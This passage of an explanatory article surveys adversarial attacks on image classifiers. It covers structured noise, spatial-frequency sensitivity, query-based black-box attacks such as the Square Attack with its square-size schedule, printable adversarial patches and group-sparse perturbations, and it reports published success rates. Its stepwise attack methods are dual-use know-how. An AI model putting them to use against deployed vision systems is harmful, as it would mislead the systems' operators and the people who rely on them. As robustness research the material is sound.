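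Unstructured patterns all do nearly the same amount of damage, because each is the sum of more than a quarter of a million coin flips whose effects average out. The damage from structured patterns varies enormously, and the weakest Gabor pattern did less than any of the 10,000 unstructured ones. The linear model predicts this for a pattern whose bands fit the weights badly.

Trying many patterns on each image widened the gap. Inception v3 misclassified 93.6% of the images under at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns, compared with 46.8% under at least one of the 10,000 unstructured patterns. For VGG-19 the figures were 98.3% and 57.1%. As with tiled noise, many images were misclassified under nearly every procedural pattern and many others under almost none.

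One Perlin pattern also worked against four different networks, causing errors on 86.7% of photographs for VGG-19, 77.4% for ResNet-50, 73.2% for Inception v3 and 58.2% for Inception-ResNet v2. Co and colleagues suggest that these networks are all sensitive to simple features such as edges and bands, which the early layers of a convolutional network detect.

Some errors look as if the classifier mistook the noise for a real texture. With one Gabor pattern, "window screen" made up 37.8% of Inception v3's wrong answers, and Perlin noise often led to "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain". But for about 80% of the Perlin patterns and 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong answer accounted for at most about a tenth of the photographs, so resemblance to one object explains only a minority of the damage.

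All of these tests used convolutional networks designed in 2019 or earlier. The success rates may not hold for newer architectures or for models trained on far more images.

### Which spatial frequencies cause errors

Block size is closely related to spatial frequency. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the picture. Broad patches of light and dark are mostly low-frequency waves, while fine grain contains high frequencies. Unstructured noise has the same average energy at every frequency. Arranging the noise in blocks shifts energy towards low frequencies without changing the total. With 8 by 8 blocks, about 60% of the energy is in waves longer than 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, compared with 1.6% for unstructured noise.

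The variance of the score shift is also the sum, over all frequencies, of the noise's energy multiplied by the energy of the classifier's weights. For tiled noise, this holds on average over the possible positions of the grid. Tiled noise therefore produces a larger variance than unstructured noise when the weights have more than their average energy at the frequencies where tiled noise has most of its energy.

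Yin and colleagues measured how real networks respond to one frequency at a time. They added a single wave to each test image, with a fixed L2 size (4 on CIFAR-10) and a random sign for each colour, and recorded the error rate. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) attributes the same finding to separate work by Tsuzuku and Sato.

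On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used waves with an L2 size of 15.7. Their definition implies that this limit applies to each colour separately, in which case the typical change is about 18 brightness steps and the wave peaks at about 25. A standard ResNet-50 was again vulnerable at all but the lowest frequencies. Waves of this size could reduce its accuracy from 76% to below 30%, though finding them might take extra queries. At a size of 24, certain single waves reduced accuracy to below 10%, and people could still recognise the pictures. The experiments used no gradients, but picking the worst wave from a large set is a mild form of optimisation.

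On CIFAR-10, both adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise made the network much more robust to high-frequency noise and slightly less robust to the lowest frequencies. In one test, where the noise had an L2 norm of 8 and contained only waves with at most one cycle across the image in each direction, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network. Yin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training make a network rely more on low-frequency information. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, reach a similar conclusion about adversarial training.

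But frequency alone does not determine the outcome. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average energy at each frequency as artificial fog. If only the frequencies mattered, this should have taught the network to cope with fog, but its accuracy on the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they replaced the fine detail of photographs with fine detail from other images, at ε = 16/255. Detail from four other photographs fooled the ten networks 26% to 39% of the time on average, while detail from a repeating pattern of concentric circles fooled them 88.7% of the time. Nobody used a classifier's gradients or outputs to draw the circles, but they were the best of three hand-drawn designs, so they are not random noise either.

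### Blocks with low frequencies and stripes with high frequencies

These results seem to conflict. Tiled noise is stronger than unstructured noise because it has more energy at low frequencies, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of their circles to high frequencies. Yin and colleagues also found that standard networks are most robust to perturbations at the lowest frequencies. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* states, citing earlier work, that classifiers are more sensitive to small perturbations at low frequencies than at high ones.

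Much of the conflict comes from the papers' different frequency cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues define high-frequency content as whatever remains after they subtract a blurred copy of the picture. Their blur has a standard deviation of 4 pixels, so the remainder keeps at least half the strength of any wave shorter than about 20 pixels. A chessboard of 8-by-8-pixel blocks repeats every 16 pixels in each direction, so most of it would count as high-frequency, even though it is coarse compared with unstructured noise. The ImageNet map by Yin and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because it stops at 31 cycles across the picture, where a horizontal or vertical wave is about 7 pixels long. Everything on the map, including the waves that did the most damage, falls in the lowest 28% of the possible frequency range in each direction.

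A stripe's frequency also depends on direction. A row one pixel high changes quickly from top to bottom but stays constant from left to right. Its effect can be larger when the weights along the row agree, even if the weights above and below it are unrelated.

The ImageNet results are consistent with standard networks being most sensitive to patterns of intermediate size, coarser than single pixels and finer than broad shading. The size at which sensitivity peaks is uncertain, because none of these experiments varied the size of a random pattern across the full range while holding ε and the L2 norm fixed and reporting the error rate at each frequency.

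Co and colleagues' own results still disagree about band width. For Gabor noise, wider bands went with more errors, with a correlation of at least 0.52 on every network, but for Perlin noise, thinner bands did more damage to the standard networks. Both results would follow if errors peaked at an intermediate width, with most of the Gabor patterns finer than that width and most of the Perlin patterns coarser. Co and colleagues say only that the two kinds of noise have different characteristics.

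Results for adversarially trained networks are more consistent, with coarse patterns doing the most damage in all three studies. Co and colleagues tested a version of Inception-ResNet v2 trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. The correlation between the width of the Gabor bands and the error rate rose to 0.90, and this network was also more vulnerable to wide Perlin bands. Zhang and colleagues also used larger circles against networks trained this way. Shrinking the pattern and repeating it six times in each direction worked best against standard networks, but two repeats worked best against three adversarially trained ones, fooling them on 48% to 62% of images. For three more robust networks, which also required the coarsest version of the pattern, the error rate rose only from 9–15% on unaltered images to 14–21%.

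Co and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves this gap because gradient-based attacks produce mostly high-frequency perturbations, so the network never learns to resist coarse ones. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations optimised against a standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while Huang and colleagues found the changes concentrated at low frequencies.

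Co and colleagues note that people notice coarse patterns more easily than fine ones of the same Lp size. At the same ε, blocks are therefore easier to see than fine noise, which partly offsets the extra damage they do.

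## Why do black-box attacks search with squares, and how do they set the size?

An attacker who cannot compute a classifier's gradient has to find by trial which way to push each pixel value, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Pushing blocks of neighbouring pixels together leaves far fewer choices to try, but it makes the attack cruder because every pixel in a block has to move the same way. Attacks usually compromise by starting with large blocks and shrinking them during the search.

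These attacks use blocks only to search for a perturbation. The finished perturbation covers the whole image at limited strength, unlike a patch.

### What an attacker gains by tying pixels together

A black-box attacker who can read the class scores learns one value of the loss per query. Measuring the gradient one pixel value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for each step of the attack. If the attacker instead changes the image in tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, with one value per colour in each tile, there are only 2,352 values to measure.

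The linear model shows what the attacker gives up in return. At a fixed ε, the best tiled perturbation gives each tile the sign that suits the sum of its weights. If the weights are Gaussian, with an average correlation of ρ inside tiles of m values, this perturbation has

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m)

times the effect of the full gradient-sign attack. For 8 by 8 tiles the factor is one eighth if the weights are uncorrelated and about a quarter if ρ is 0.05. A quarter of the full effect is still about 79 times the typical effect of unstructured noise at the same ε. The attacker has cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 64 and lost a factor of four in strength.

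This can work even when neighbouring gradient values share a sign only slightly more often than chance. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the largest 2% of gradient values in ImageNet networks. Stretches with the same sign averaged only about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. Nearby gradient values can still be correlated when these stretches are so short, because two Gaussian values with a correlation of 0.05 share a sign only about 52% of the time. A correlation strong enough to double the effect of tiled noise would hardly show in the signs of single pixels.

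### Attacks on a fixed grid

Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry's 2018 bandits attack uses the correlation. It estimates the gradient from differences in the loss between queries, using tiles to reduce the number of unknowns, and then follows the estimate as a white-box attacker would follow the real gradient. Moon, An and Song's 2019 parsimonious attack does not estimate the gradient. It changes each value by either +ε or −ε, because successful L-infinity perturbations mostly lie at those extremes, and searches for a good sign for each cell of a coarse grid. It then splits the cells into smaller ones and searches again.

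Meunier and colleagues kept the fixed tiles but searched with evolution strategies, which draw candidate patterns from a probability distribution and shift it towards those that worked best. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on InceptionV3 at ε = 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The counts again appear to be tiles per side, so the tiles are about 10 pixels wide in the first pair of columns and 6 in the second.

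| Search method | Average queries, 30 tiles | Success, 30 tiles | Average queries, 50 tiles | Success, 50 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1,007 | 95.3% | 995 | 95.1% |
| (1+1) evolution strategy | 466 | 95.2% | 510 | 97.3% |
| CMA-ES, one step size per tile | 533 | 97.2% | 623 | 98.7% |
| CMA-ES, also learning which tiles to change together | 589 | 98.9% | 630 | 99.2% |
| CMA-ES, one step size per tile, +ε or −ε only | 424 | 97.7% | 485 | 97.4% |

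All four evolution strategies needed fewer queries with larger tiles, but the three that could use any value between −ε and +ε fooled more images with smaller tiles. Large tiles fool the easy images in few queries, but some images need a finer pattern than large tiles can make. The parsimonious attack, which refines its grid as it runs, averaged 702 queries and succeeded on 98.4% of images.

Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen wrong class, needed far more queries. With 50 tiles and a limit of 100,000 queries, the full version of CMA-ES succeeded on every image, using 6,662 queries on average. The parsimonious attack also succeeded on every image, averaging 7,184 queries, while the bandits attack averaged 25,341 and failed on 7.5% of images.

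### The Square Attack, step by step

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) can place squares anywhere in the image rather than on a grid, and it shrinks them on a fixed schedule.

The L-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, it picks a random sign for each color channel and shifts that channel's values by +ε or −ε. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them.

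At each step, the attack picks a random position for a square and a random sign for each colour channel. Inside the square, it sets the perturbation in each channel to +ε or −ε, according to that sign. It then queries the classifier and calculates the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin has fallen, the attack keeps the new square. Otherwise, it restores the previous perturbation. The search stops when the margin drops below zero, because the classifier is then wrong.

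Every pixel value is therefore changed by the full ε from the first query to the last, except those that reach black or white. At ε = 0.05 on a 224 by 224 image, the perturbation's L2 size stays at about 19.4, the same as for unstructured noise that moves every value by ε. The search improves on noise by optimising only how the positive and negative changes are arranged, without making the perturbation larger.

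The side of the square is

h = √(p × w²), rounded to the nearest whole number,

where w is the width of the image and p is the share of its area that one square covers. For untargeted L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, p starts at 0.05. In a search of 10,000 steps, p halves eight times, which divides the side by about 1.4 each time. For an image 224 pixels wide, the schedule works out as follows.

| From step | Share of the area, p | Side of the square in pixels |
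|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare shrinking the squares to reducing the step size in gradient methods. Early in the search, most signs in the perturbation are still random, so a large square has a fair chance of lowering the margin. Later, a large square would overwrite many signs that already work, and only small corrections are likely to help.

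The starting value of p is the attack's only free setting, and it matters little. Against ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the attack fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly, using starting values from 0.0125 to 0.4, which give squares 25 to 142 pixels wide. The average number of queries stayed below 140 and the median below 20. With the default p, half of the successes took 11 queries or fewer, while the squares were still at least 35 pixels wide, so the smallest squares matter only for images that are harder to attack.

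The default p is different for other tasks. Targeted L-infinity attacks on ImageNet start with p = 0.01. For CIFAR-10, p is 0.3, and for some tests on handwritten digits it is as high as 0.8, so a single square can cover most of the picture.

Under an L2 budget, strengthening one part of the perturbation means weakening another, so the L2 version picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget in the other. The pattern it adds has two halves of opposite sign, each strongest near its centre. The windows start at 10% of the image area, about 71 pixels wide, and never shrink below 3 pixels.

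### Do squares work because of convolutional filters?

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by how a convolutional network processes an image. Its first layer slides small filters over the picture, and each filter multiplies the s by s pixels under it by fixed weights and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε can change a filter's output most by perturbing every pixel under it. They therefore look for the shape of k pixels that contains the largest number of complete s by s windows. An a by b rectangle contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) of them, and for a fixed area this number is highest when the rectangle is a square or nearly one.

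A 7 by 7 filter fits entirely inside a 50 by 50 square at 1,936 positions. It fits inside a 25 by 100 rectangle, which has the same 2,500 pixels, at 1,786 positions, only 8% fewer. If the 2,500 pixels were scattered at random, it would fit practically nowhere. The argument therefore strongly supports keeping the pixels together, but only weakly supports choosing squares over moderately long rectangles.

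The argument also depends on assumptions that the attack does not satisfy. It considers only the largest change that could occur in the first layer. To cause that change, the perturbation's sign at each pixel would have to match the sign of the filter's weight, but the attack uses a single sign per colour across the square. A filter that detects edges typically has weights that add up to about zero, so it would respond mainly at the border of a uniform square. Andriushchenko and colleagues present the argument as intuition, and their experiment is better evidence.

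The experiments attacked a standard ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 on 1,000 images, varying the shape of the updates and the number of random signs. Every version in the table started from vertical stripes.

| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | 153 | 15 |
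| Square | One for all colours | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | 73 | 11 |

Every version of the attack, even those that changed scattered pixels, eventually succeeded on every image. Squares only made the search about five times faster.

Sharing a sign within each colour cut the average number of queries from 153 to 73 for squares, but only from 401 to 339 for scattered pixels. The linear model predicts this difference, since the weights of distant pixels are only weakly correlated. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the gain for squares in a similar way.

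The linear model does not explain why squares also did better when every value had its own sign, needing 153 queries against 401. If the gradient's energy is spread evenly, independent changes should have the same typical effect wherever the pixels are. The filter argument could explain the gap, because changes inside a square fall under the same filters. An uneven gradient could also explain it, since a square sometimes lands entirely on a sensitive region and the search keeps only the squares that help.

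Replacing squares with rectangles raised the query count from 73 to 93, but this comparison mixes the effect of shape with that of size. The experimenters drew each rectangle by multiplying each side of the square by its own random factor. The average area matched the square's, but a typical rectangle had only about 40% of that area, and half were at least three times as long as they were wide. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because ten runs of the full attack with different random seeds averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of only 2.

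The starting stripes also reduced the number of queries. Replacing them with independent random signs raised the average from 73 to 91 queries and the median from 11 to 26. None of the tests restricted the squares to a grid without changing anything else, so the benefit of free placement remains unmeasured.

Like tiled noise, uniform squares have almost no effect where the gradient's sign alternates in a chessboard pattern, so the search can get no signal there. For this reason, the proof that the search eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero covers only the slower version with independent signs. The proof also assumes a smooth loss and no limits on the perturbation.

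### Query counts from 2019 and 2020

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their attack with earlier attacks on three networks, using ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3: average queries | Inception v3: failures | ResNet-50: average queries | VGG-16: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 3.4% | 727 | 394 |
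| Parsimonious | 722 | 1.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Full CMA-ES on tiles | 630 | 0.8% | 270 | 219 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 0.3% | 73 | 31 |

The median for VGG-16 was a single query, so the starting stripes were enough for at least half of the images, without any squares. In the targeted test on Inception v3, the Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 4,584 queries, about two thirds as many as CMA-ES needed.

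These query counts depend heavily on the budget. When ε was reduced from 0.05 to 4/255 (about 0.016), the average for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652 queries, although the attack still failed on only 0.3% of images. With an L2 budget of 5, about a quarter of the L2 size of the perturbation at ε = 0.05, the attack averaged 616 queries and failed on 0.7%.

All three networks were undefended and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how many queries a current system would withstand. They do show how much faster the search became between 2018 and 2020.

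### Choosing a block size for each image

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, has less information than the Square Attack because it receives only the classifier's top label, not its scores. Most queries therefore show only that the label has not changed. This makes a good starting pattern more useful, and DPAttack builds one from the image before making any queries.

The method divides the image into blocks of w by w pixels and writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. It adds random noise to the strength of each wave, with more noise for waves whose strength varies more between blocks of the original image. It then converts the result back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each change. The pattern covers the whole image and varies within blocks, but neighbouring pixels often share a sign.

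On ResNet-50, a typical pattern of this kind changed the classifier's answer at an L-infinity size of 0.069, while Gaussian noise needed 0.341. Much of that fivefold gap comes from the choice of norm, because the largest values in Gaussian noise are far above its typical ones. In L2 size, the gap was about 1.8-fold, with 26.1 for the structured pattern and 46.7 for the noise.

The best block width differed between networks. Of the widths tested on ImageNet (4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels), 16 worked best against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 and 4 against the vision transformer ViT-B-32. Width had only a mild effect on success rates but a larger one on the number of queries. Liu and colleagues therefore added a procedure that selects a width for each image, using about 15 queries on standard networks and 25 on robust ones.

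Liu and colleagues' results give only weak support for choosing the width per image. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, with a limit of 50 queries, the per-image procedure had a success rate of 55.0%, compared with 51.5% for the best fixed width. At 200 queries the two were about equal, with 75.0% for the procedure and 75.5% for the fixed width, and at 1,000 the procedure led by 97.5% to 95.5%. Each test used 200 images, so a gap of two points is four images. With a limit of 10 queries, the fixed width fooled 37% of images, while the procedure had not yet finished choosing a width. On adversarially trained networks, the fixed width did slightly better. However, it had an advantage because Liu and colleagues picked it for its average success rate in these same tests.

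Following the starting pattern during the search made a clearer difference. Earlier label-only attacks flip the signs in half of the list of pixel values, then in quarters and so on, regardless of the starting pattern. DPAttack instead flips whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign. With a limit of 500 queries, this raised the success rate from 77.0% to 85.5% on a vision transformer and from 37.0% to 50.5% on the robust WideResNet-50. The two searches did equally well when the starting pattern had the same sign everywhere, because there were no runs to preserve.

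### Results against defended networks

Random search has an advantage over gradient attacks when a defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one such defence, which averages the classifier's outputs over random points around the image. At ε = 8/255 on ImageNet, the defended network kept 76.1% accuracy against the white-box PGD attack but only 0.4% against the Square Attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, includes the Square Attack alongside white-box methods.

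Adversarially trained networks resist the search much better. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared fourteen black-box attacks with AutoAttack on adversarially trained ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255.

| Adversarially trained network | Fooled by AutoAttack | Fooled by the Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% |
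| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% |

In the earlier study, the Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images at the same ε, though the query limits may have differed. On the defended networks, it found between a third and two fifths as many errors as AutoAttack, so its success rate greatly understates how vulnerable those networks are.

None of the other thirteen black-box attacks fooled any of these five networks on more than 5% of images. Most of them optimise a perturbation on a substitute network and rely on it also fooling the real one, and the substitutes in these tests were undefended. When Djilani and colleagues added robust substitutes, the success rate of one attack that combines substitutes with queries rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against Swin-L, overtaking the Square Attack.

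## How much damage can one optimised block do?

One optimised block covering about 2% of a photograph can usually make a standard classifier output the label an attacker has chosen, even if the block is in a corner away from the main object. These attacks are white-box, and they limit the block's area but not how much each pixel inside it may change.

### Optimising the inside of a block

The attacker first fixes the region with a mask m, which is zero outside the block. In LaVAN, the attack by Karmon and colleagues, the block starts out black. At each step the attacker runs the altered image x′ through the network and computes the gradient of

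z_target(x′) − z_source(x′),

where z is the score a class receives before the network converts scores to probabilities. The target is the wrong class the attacker wants and the source is the network's original answer. Following this gradient raises the first score and lowers the second. Multiplying the gradient by m sets it to zero outside the block, so only the block changes. The attacker repeats the step until the target class reaches a probability of 90%, or gives up after 10,000 steps.

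Karmon and colleagues ran the attack in two settings. In the first, the values in the block could be any number, including numbers that no image file can store. They compare this to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. In the second, they cut every value back to the valid range from 0 to 1 after each step, so the result was a real picture.

The blocks measured 42 by 42 pixels, or 2.0% of the area of a 299 by 299 image. In the linear model, a block of this size that can use any valid colours has about the same effect as a whole-image attack with ε = 2.5/255. That is a substantial attack on an undefended network, since even the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, almost always succeeded at ε = 4/255.

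### One photograph or any photograph

A block can be made for one photograph and one position, or it can be universal, meaning that the same block has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen. To make a universal block, Karmon and colleagues picked a random photograph from a set of 100 and a random position before every gradient step, so the block could not depend on any particular background. They made universal blocks for 14 target classes and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

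The table gives the results against Inception v3. Blocks made for a single photograph were also placed near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the main object.

| Block | Values allowed | Target class with at least 90% probability | Target class is the top answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one photograph | Any number | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal | Any number | 43% | 89% | 100% |
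| Universal | Valid colours | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The first row comes from about 100 combinations of photograph, target and position (the paper gives both 100 and 110). The 98% applies only to blocks whose colour values could not exist in a picture, and there is no matching row for valid colours. The last row is the most relevant to a real image, and its success rate is still high for a targeted attack on unseen photographs.

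Some classes were much easier to target than others. With valid colours, the "baseball" block gave its target an average probability above 90% on most source classes, while the "volcano" block rarely got above 30%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small block can imitate a baseball's local texture more easily than a volcano's overall shape. Many of the blocks did look like miniature versions of their targets, with fur, eyes or beaks. The source class also mattered, and nearly every block failed on pictures of hatchets and academic gowns.

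### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had already published a universal block that attackers could print and place in a real scene. Their block p maximises

E[log Pr(target | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A pastes the block into photograph x at location l after applying a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. E is the average over random photographs, locations and transformations. A printed block will appear at an unpredictable angle and distance, so the attacker trains it on many of them.

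In their white-box test, Brown and colleagues trained one block against five ImageNet networks together and measured its average success on all five. In their black-box test, they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth. They tested each block size on 400 photographs, placing the block at a random position each time. According to Karmon and colleagues' summary, the white-box block had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, which is a square 71 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. A version disguised with a tie-dye pattern had to cover about 35%.

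In one scene, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the block was printed as a sticker and placed on the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also tested the block against a phone app whose network they had not trained on, and found that it worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

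The 10% and 2% figures don't show that LaVAN is five times as efficient, because the LaVAN blocks had to fool only one network, at one size and angle, and the figures count different kinds of success. When limited to valid colours, the LaVAN blocks also produced the target class less often, on 74.1% of attempts.

### Content or covering?

A block hides part of the picture, so some of the damage could come from what it covers rather than what it contains. Karmon and colleagues largely ruled this out for small blocks by keeping them off the main object. Their single-photograph experiment incidentally gave even better evidence. When they shifted a finished block by one pixel, the network went back to the original class with high confidence. The shifted block had the same size and garish content and covered nearly the same pixels, so covering the corner or adding a strange texture to it was not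 enough to cause the error.

Such a block also failed when moved to another photograph, unless it was moved with a border of the original photograph about a quarter of the block's width on each side. These blocks evidently depend on the pixels around them, and universal training removes much of that dependence.

The kinds of errors also suggest that the block's content matters, not only what it covers. Universal blocks with valid colours caused an error on 78.9% of attempts. On 74.1% of attempts, the classifier gave the attacker's intended target, which accounts for about 94% of the errors. A block that only hid useful parts of the image would cause a wider mix of errors.

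As another control, Brown and colleagues in *Adversarial Patch* pasted a photograph of a real toaster into the test images at the same range of sizes as the optimised block. The photograph performed poorly by comparison, so optimisation adds something beyond putting a toaster in the scene. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) repeated the comparison with ten random target classes. It trained each sticker on 999 photographs, one from each ImageNet class except the target, and placed it at random positions. These stickers did about as well as those of Brown and colleagues, and better than a large pasted image of the target class.

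Neither the LaVAN nor the *Adversarial Patch* experiments tested a plain grey block or a block of random pixels at the same size and position. The toaster photograph is not a substitute for this control, because that test counted only "toaster" answers and left out images that became unrecognisable for other reasons. It is therefore unknown how much of the damage from large, randomly placed blocks is due only to covering the object, which they sometimes do. For a 2% block in a corner, that share is probably close to zero.

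### Why a small block can outweigh the object

Brown and colleagues attribute the block's effect to how classifiers are trained. A photograph may contain several items, but its label names only one, so the network must learn which is most salient. An optimised block can be far more salient to the network than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues tested whether the block dominated the network's response by following the gradient back from the wrong answer to the right one and recording which pixels changed most. If it did, most of the change should have been inside the block. They then ranked the 42 by 42 windows in each picture by how much their pixels changed. When they ranked windows by their largest single value, the top window overlapped the block in fewer than 1% of cases. When they ranked by the total, the figure was at most 0.15% for blocks with out-of-range colours and about 5%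 for blocks with valid colours. A window placed at random would overlap a block in the corner about 2.6% of the time.

Despite this result, the block is certainly the cause of the error, because putting the original pixels back would restore the original image and the right answer. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change, and slightly altering a strong block may do little when the target class is already far ahead. The experiment shows that gradient maps are a poor way to find a block.

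### Limiting the number of groups

A LaVAN attacker chooses the region in advance. Structured sparse attacks let the optimisation choose it, and they may spread the change over several regions. StrAttack, the method in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, adds the penalty

τ × Σ ‖δ_G‖

to the attacker's objective, where δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside group G, ‖δ_G‖ is its L2 size and τ sets how much the penalty counts. At each step, the method shrinks every group's L2 size by a fixed amount, and any group smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. Weak groups disappear and strong ones survive.

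The paper compares StrAttack with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, using 100 ImageNet photographs and nine target classes for each. In the average case, both attacks succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed nearly all of the roughly 268,000 values in each image, while StrAttack changed about 52,000 but altered them more. StrAttack's perturbation had an L2 size of 1.06, compared with 0.68 for Carlini and Wagner's, and its largest change to any value was about 19 brightness steps, compared with about 8.

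In the best case for the attacker, StrAttack needed to change only 5.4% of the values, and its L2 size was 1.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. Under the linear model, this ratio would have been 4.3 if the gradient's energy were spread evenly, and 1.5 if those values held about 43% of the energy. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it suggests that real networks are much more sensitive in some places than in others.

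But the faint changes elsewhere in an ordinary perturbation also matter. When the experimenters kept only the strongest changes in each of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, matching the number of values that StrAttack changed, only 6.7% of the perturbations still worked. An attacker who wants a concentrated perturbation therefore has to optimise for one from the start.

Later attacks concentrate the change further. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, report that for targeted attacks in the average case, their method increased group-wise sparsity over earlier methods by 38.4% on ImageNet and 50.9% on CIFAR-10, with a 100% success rate. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* introduced ATOS and compared it with GSE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, GSE changed 558 pixels on average and succeeded on 98.4% of photographs,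 while ATOS changed 666 and succeeded on all of them. ATOS kept its changes in fewer 8 by 8 windows, so which attack is more concentrated depends on whether one counts pixels or windows.

### What grouping costs

An attacker who can change scattered pixels can pick the most sensitive ones anywhere in the image, whereas a block also includes their less sensitive neighbours. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* gives a sense of how much this restriction matters, because its ATOS attack can minimise either the number of pixels or the number of 16 by 16 windows it changes. All the attacks in the table are white-box and untargeted, and each fooled the network on every photograph.

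| Network | Limit on strength | Scattered pixels needed | Grouped pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | None | 98 | 666 |
| ViT-S/16 | None | 211 | 860 |
| ResNet-152 | Penalty on the largest change | 739 | 1,342 |
| ViT-S/16 | Penalty on the largest change | 459 | 1,249 |

With no limit on strength, grouping multiplied the number of changed pixels by about seven for the convolutional network and four for the vision transformer. With the penalty, it multiplied the number by about two and three respectively, though the grouped changes were also stronger, at about 7 brightness steps compared with 5. These ratios overstate how many extra pixels grouping needs, because the grouped version gains little by leaving pixels unchanged in a window it already uses. A change to 860 pixels affects only 1.7% of a 224 by 224 image.

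*Sparse-PGD* holds the pixel count roughly constant instead. Its attack scores every possible block position, adjusts the scores by gradient steps and perturbs the highest-scoring blocks. A block size of one pixel gives the scattered version. The table shows the share of images that networks still classified correctly after a combination of this attack and Sparse-RS, a black-box random search. Perturbed pixels could take any valid colour. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

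| Pixels changed | Standard network | Network trained against scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: none | 93.9% | 89.8% |
| 20 scattered pixels | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| Two 3 × 3 blocks (18 pixels) | 1.7% | 46.7% |
| One 5 × 5 block (25 pixels) | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet-100: none | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 200 scattered pixels | 0.0% | 61.2% |
| Two 10 × 10 blocks (200 pixels) | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| One row (224 pixels) | 5.2% | 65.8% |

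Grouping the altered pixels into blocks weakened the attack very little on standard networks. Two 10 by 10 blocks, covering 0.4% of the picture, left only 4.0% of the images correctly classified. Altering scattered pixels left none correctly classified, so this test is too easy for the attacker to show how large the gap would be with fewer altered pixels.

The search explains why blocks appear far more damaging than scattered pixels in the right-hand column, as it did when Botocan and colleagues tested square patches against ALIGN. Scattered pixels can form the same two 10 by 10 blocks, so the best scattered attack must leave at most 10.0% of the images correct. The search left 61.2% correct, so it missed successful perturbations for at least half of the test images. *Sparse-PGD* notes that training against sparse attacks makes gradients less useful to the attacker. Grouping pixels helps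 here because there are far fewer sets of blocks to search than sets of single pixels.

Blocks did less damage than the same number of scattered pixels to object detectors, which locate every object in a picture. Against the detector YOLOv8-M, 1,600 scattered pixels reduced the standard accuracy score from 55.1 to 15.5, while 100 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduced it to 40.1. *Sparse-PGD* attributes this difference to the spread of scattered pixels over pictures that contain many objects. A classifier gives a single answer, so one well-placed block may be enough to change it.

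### A faint block

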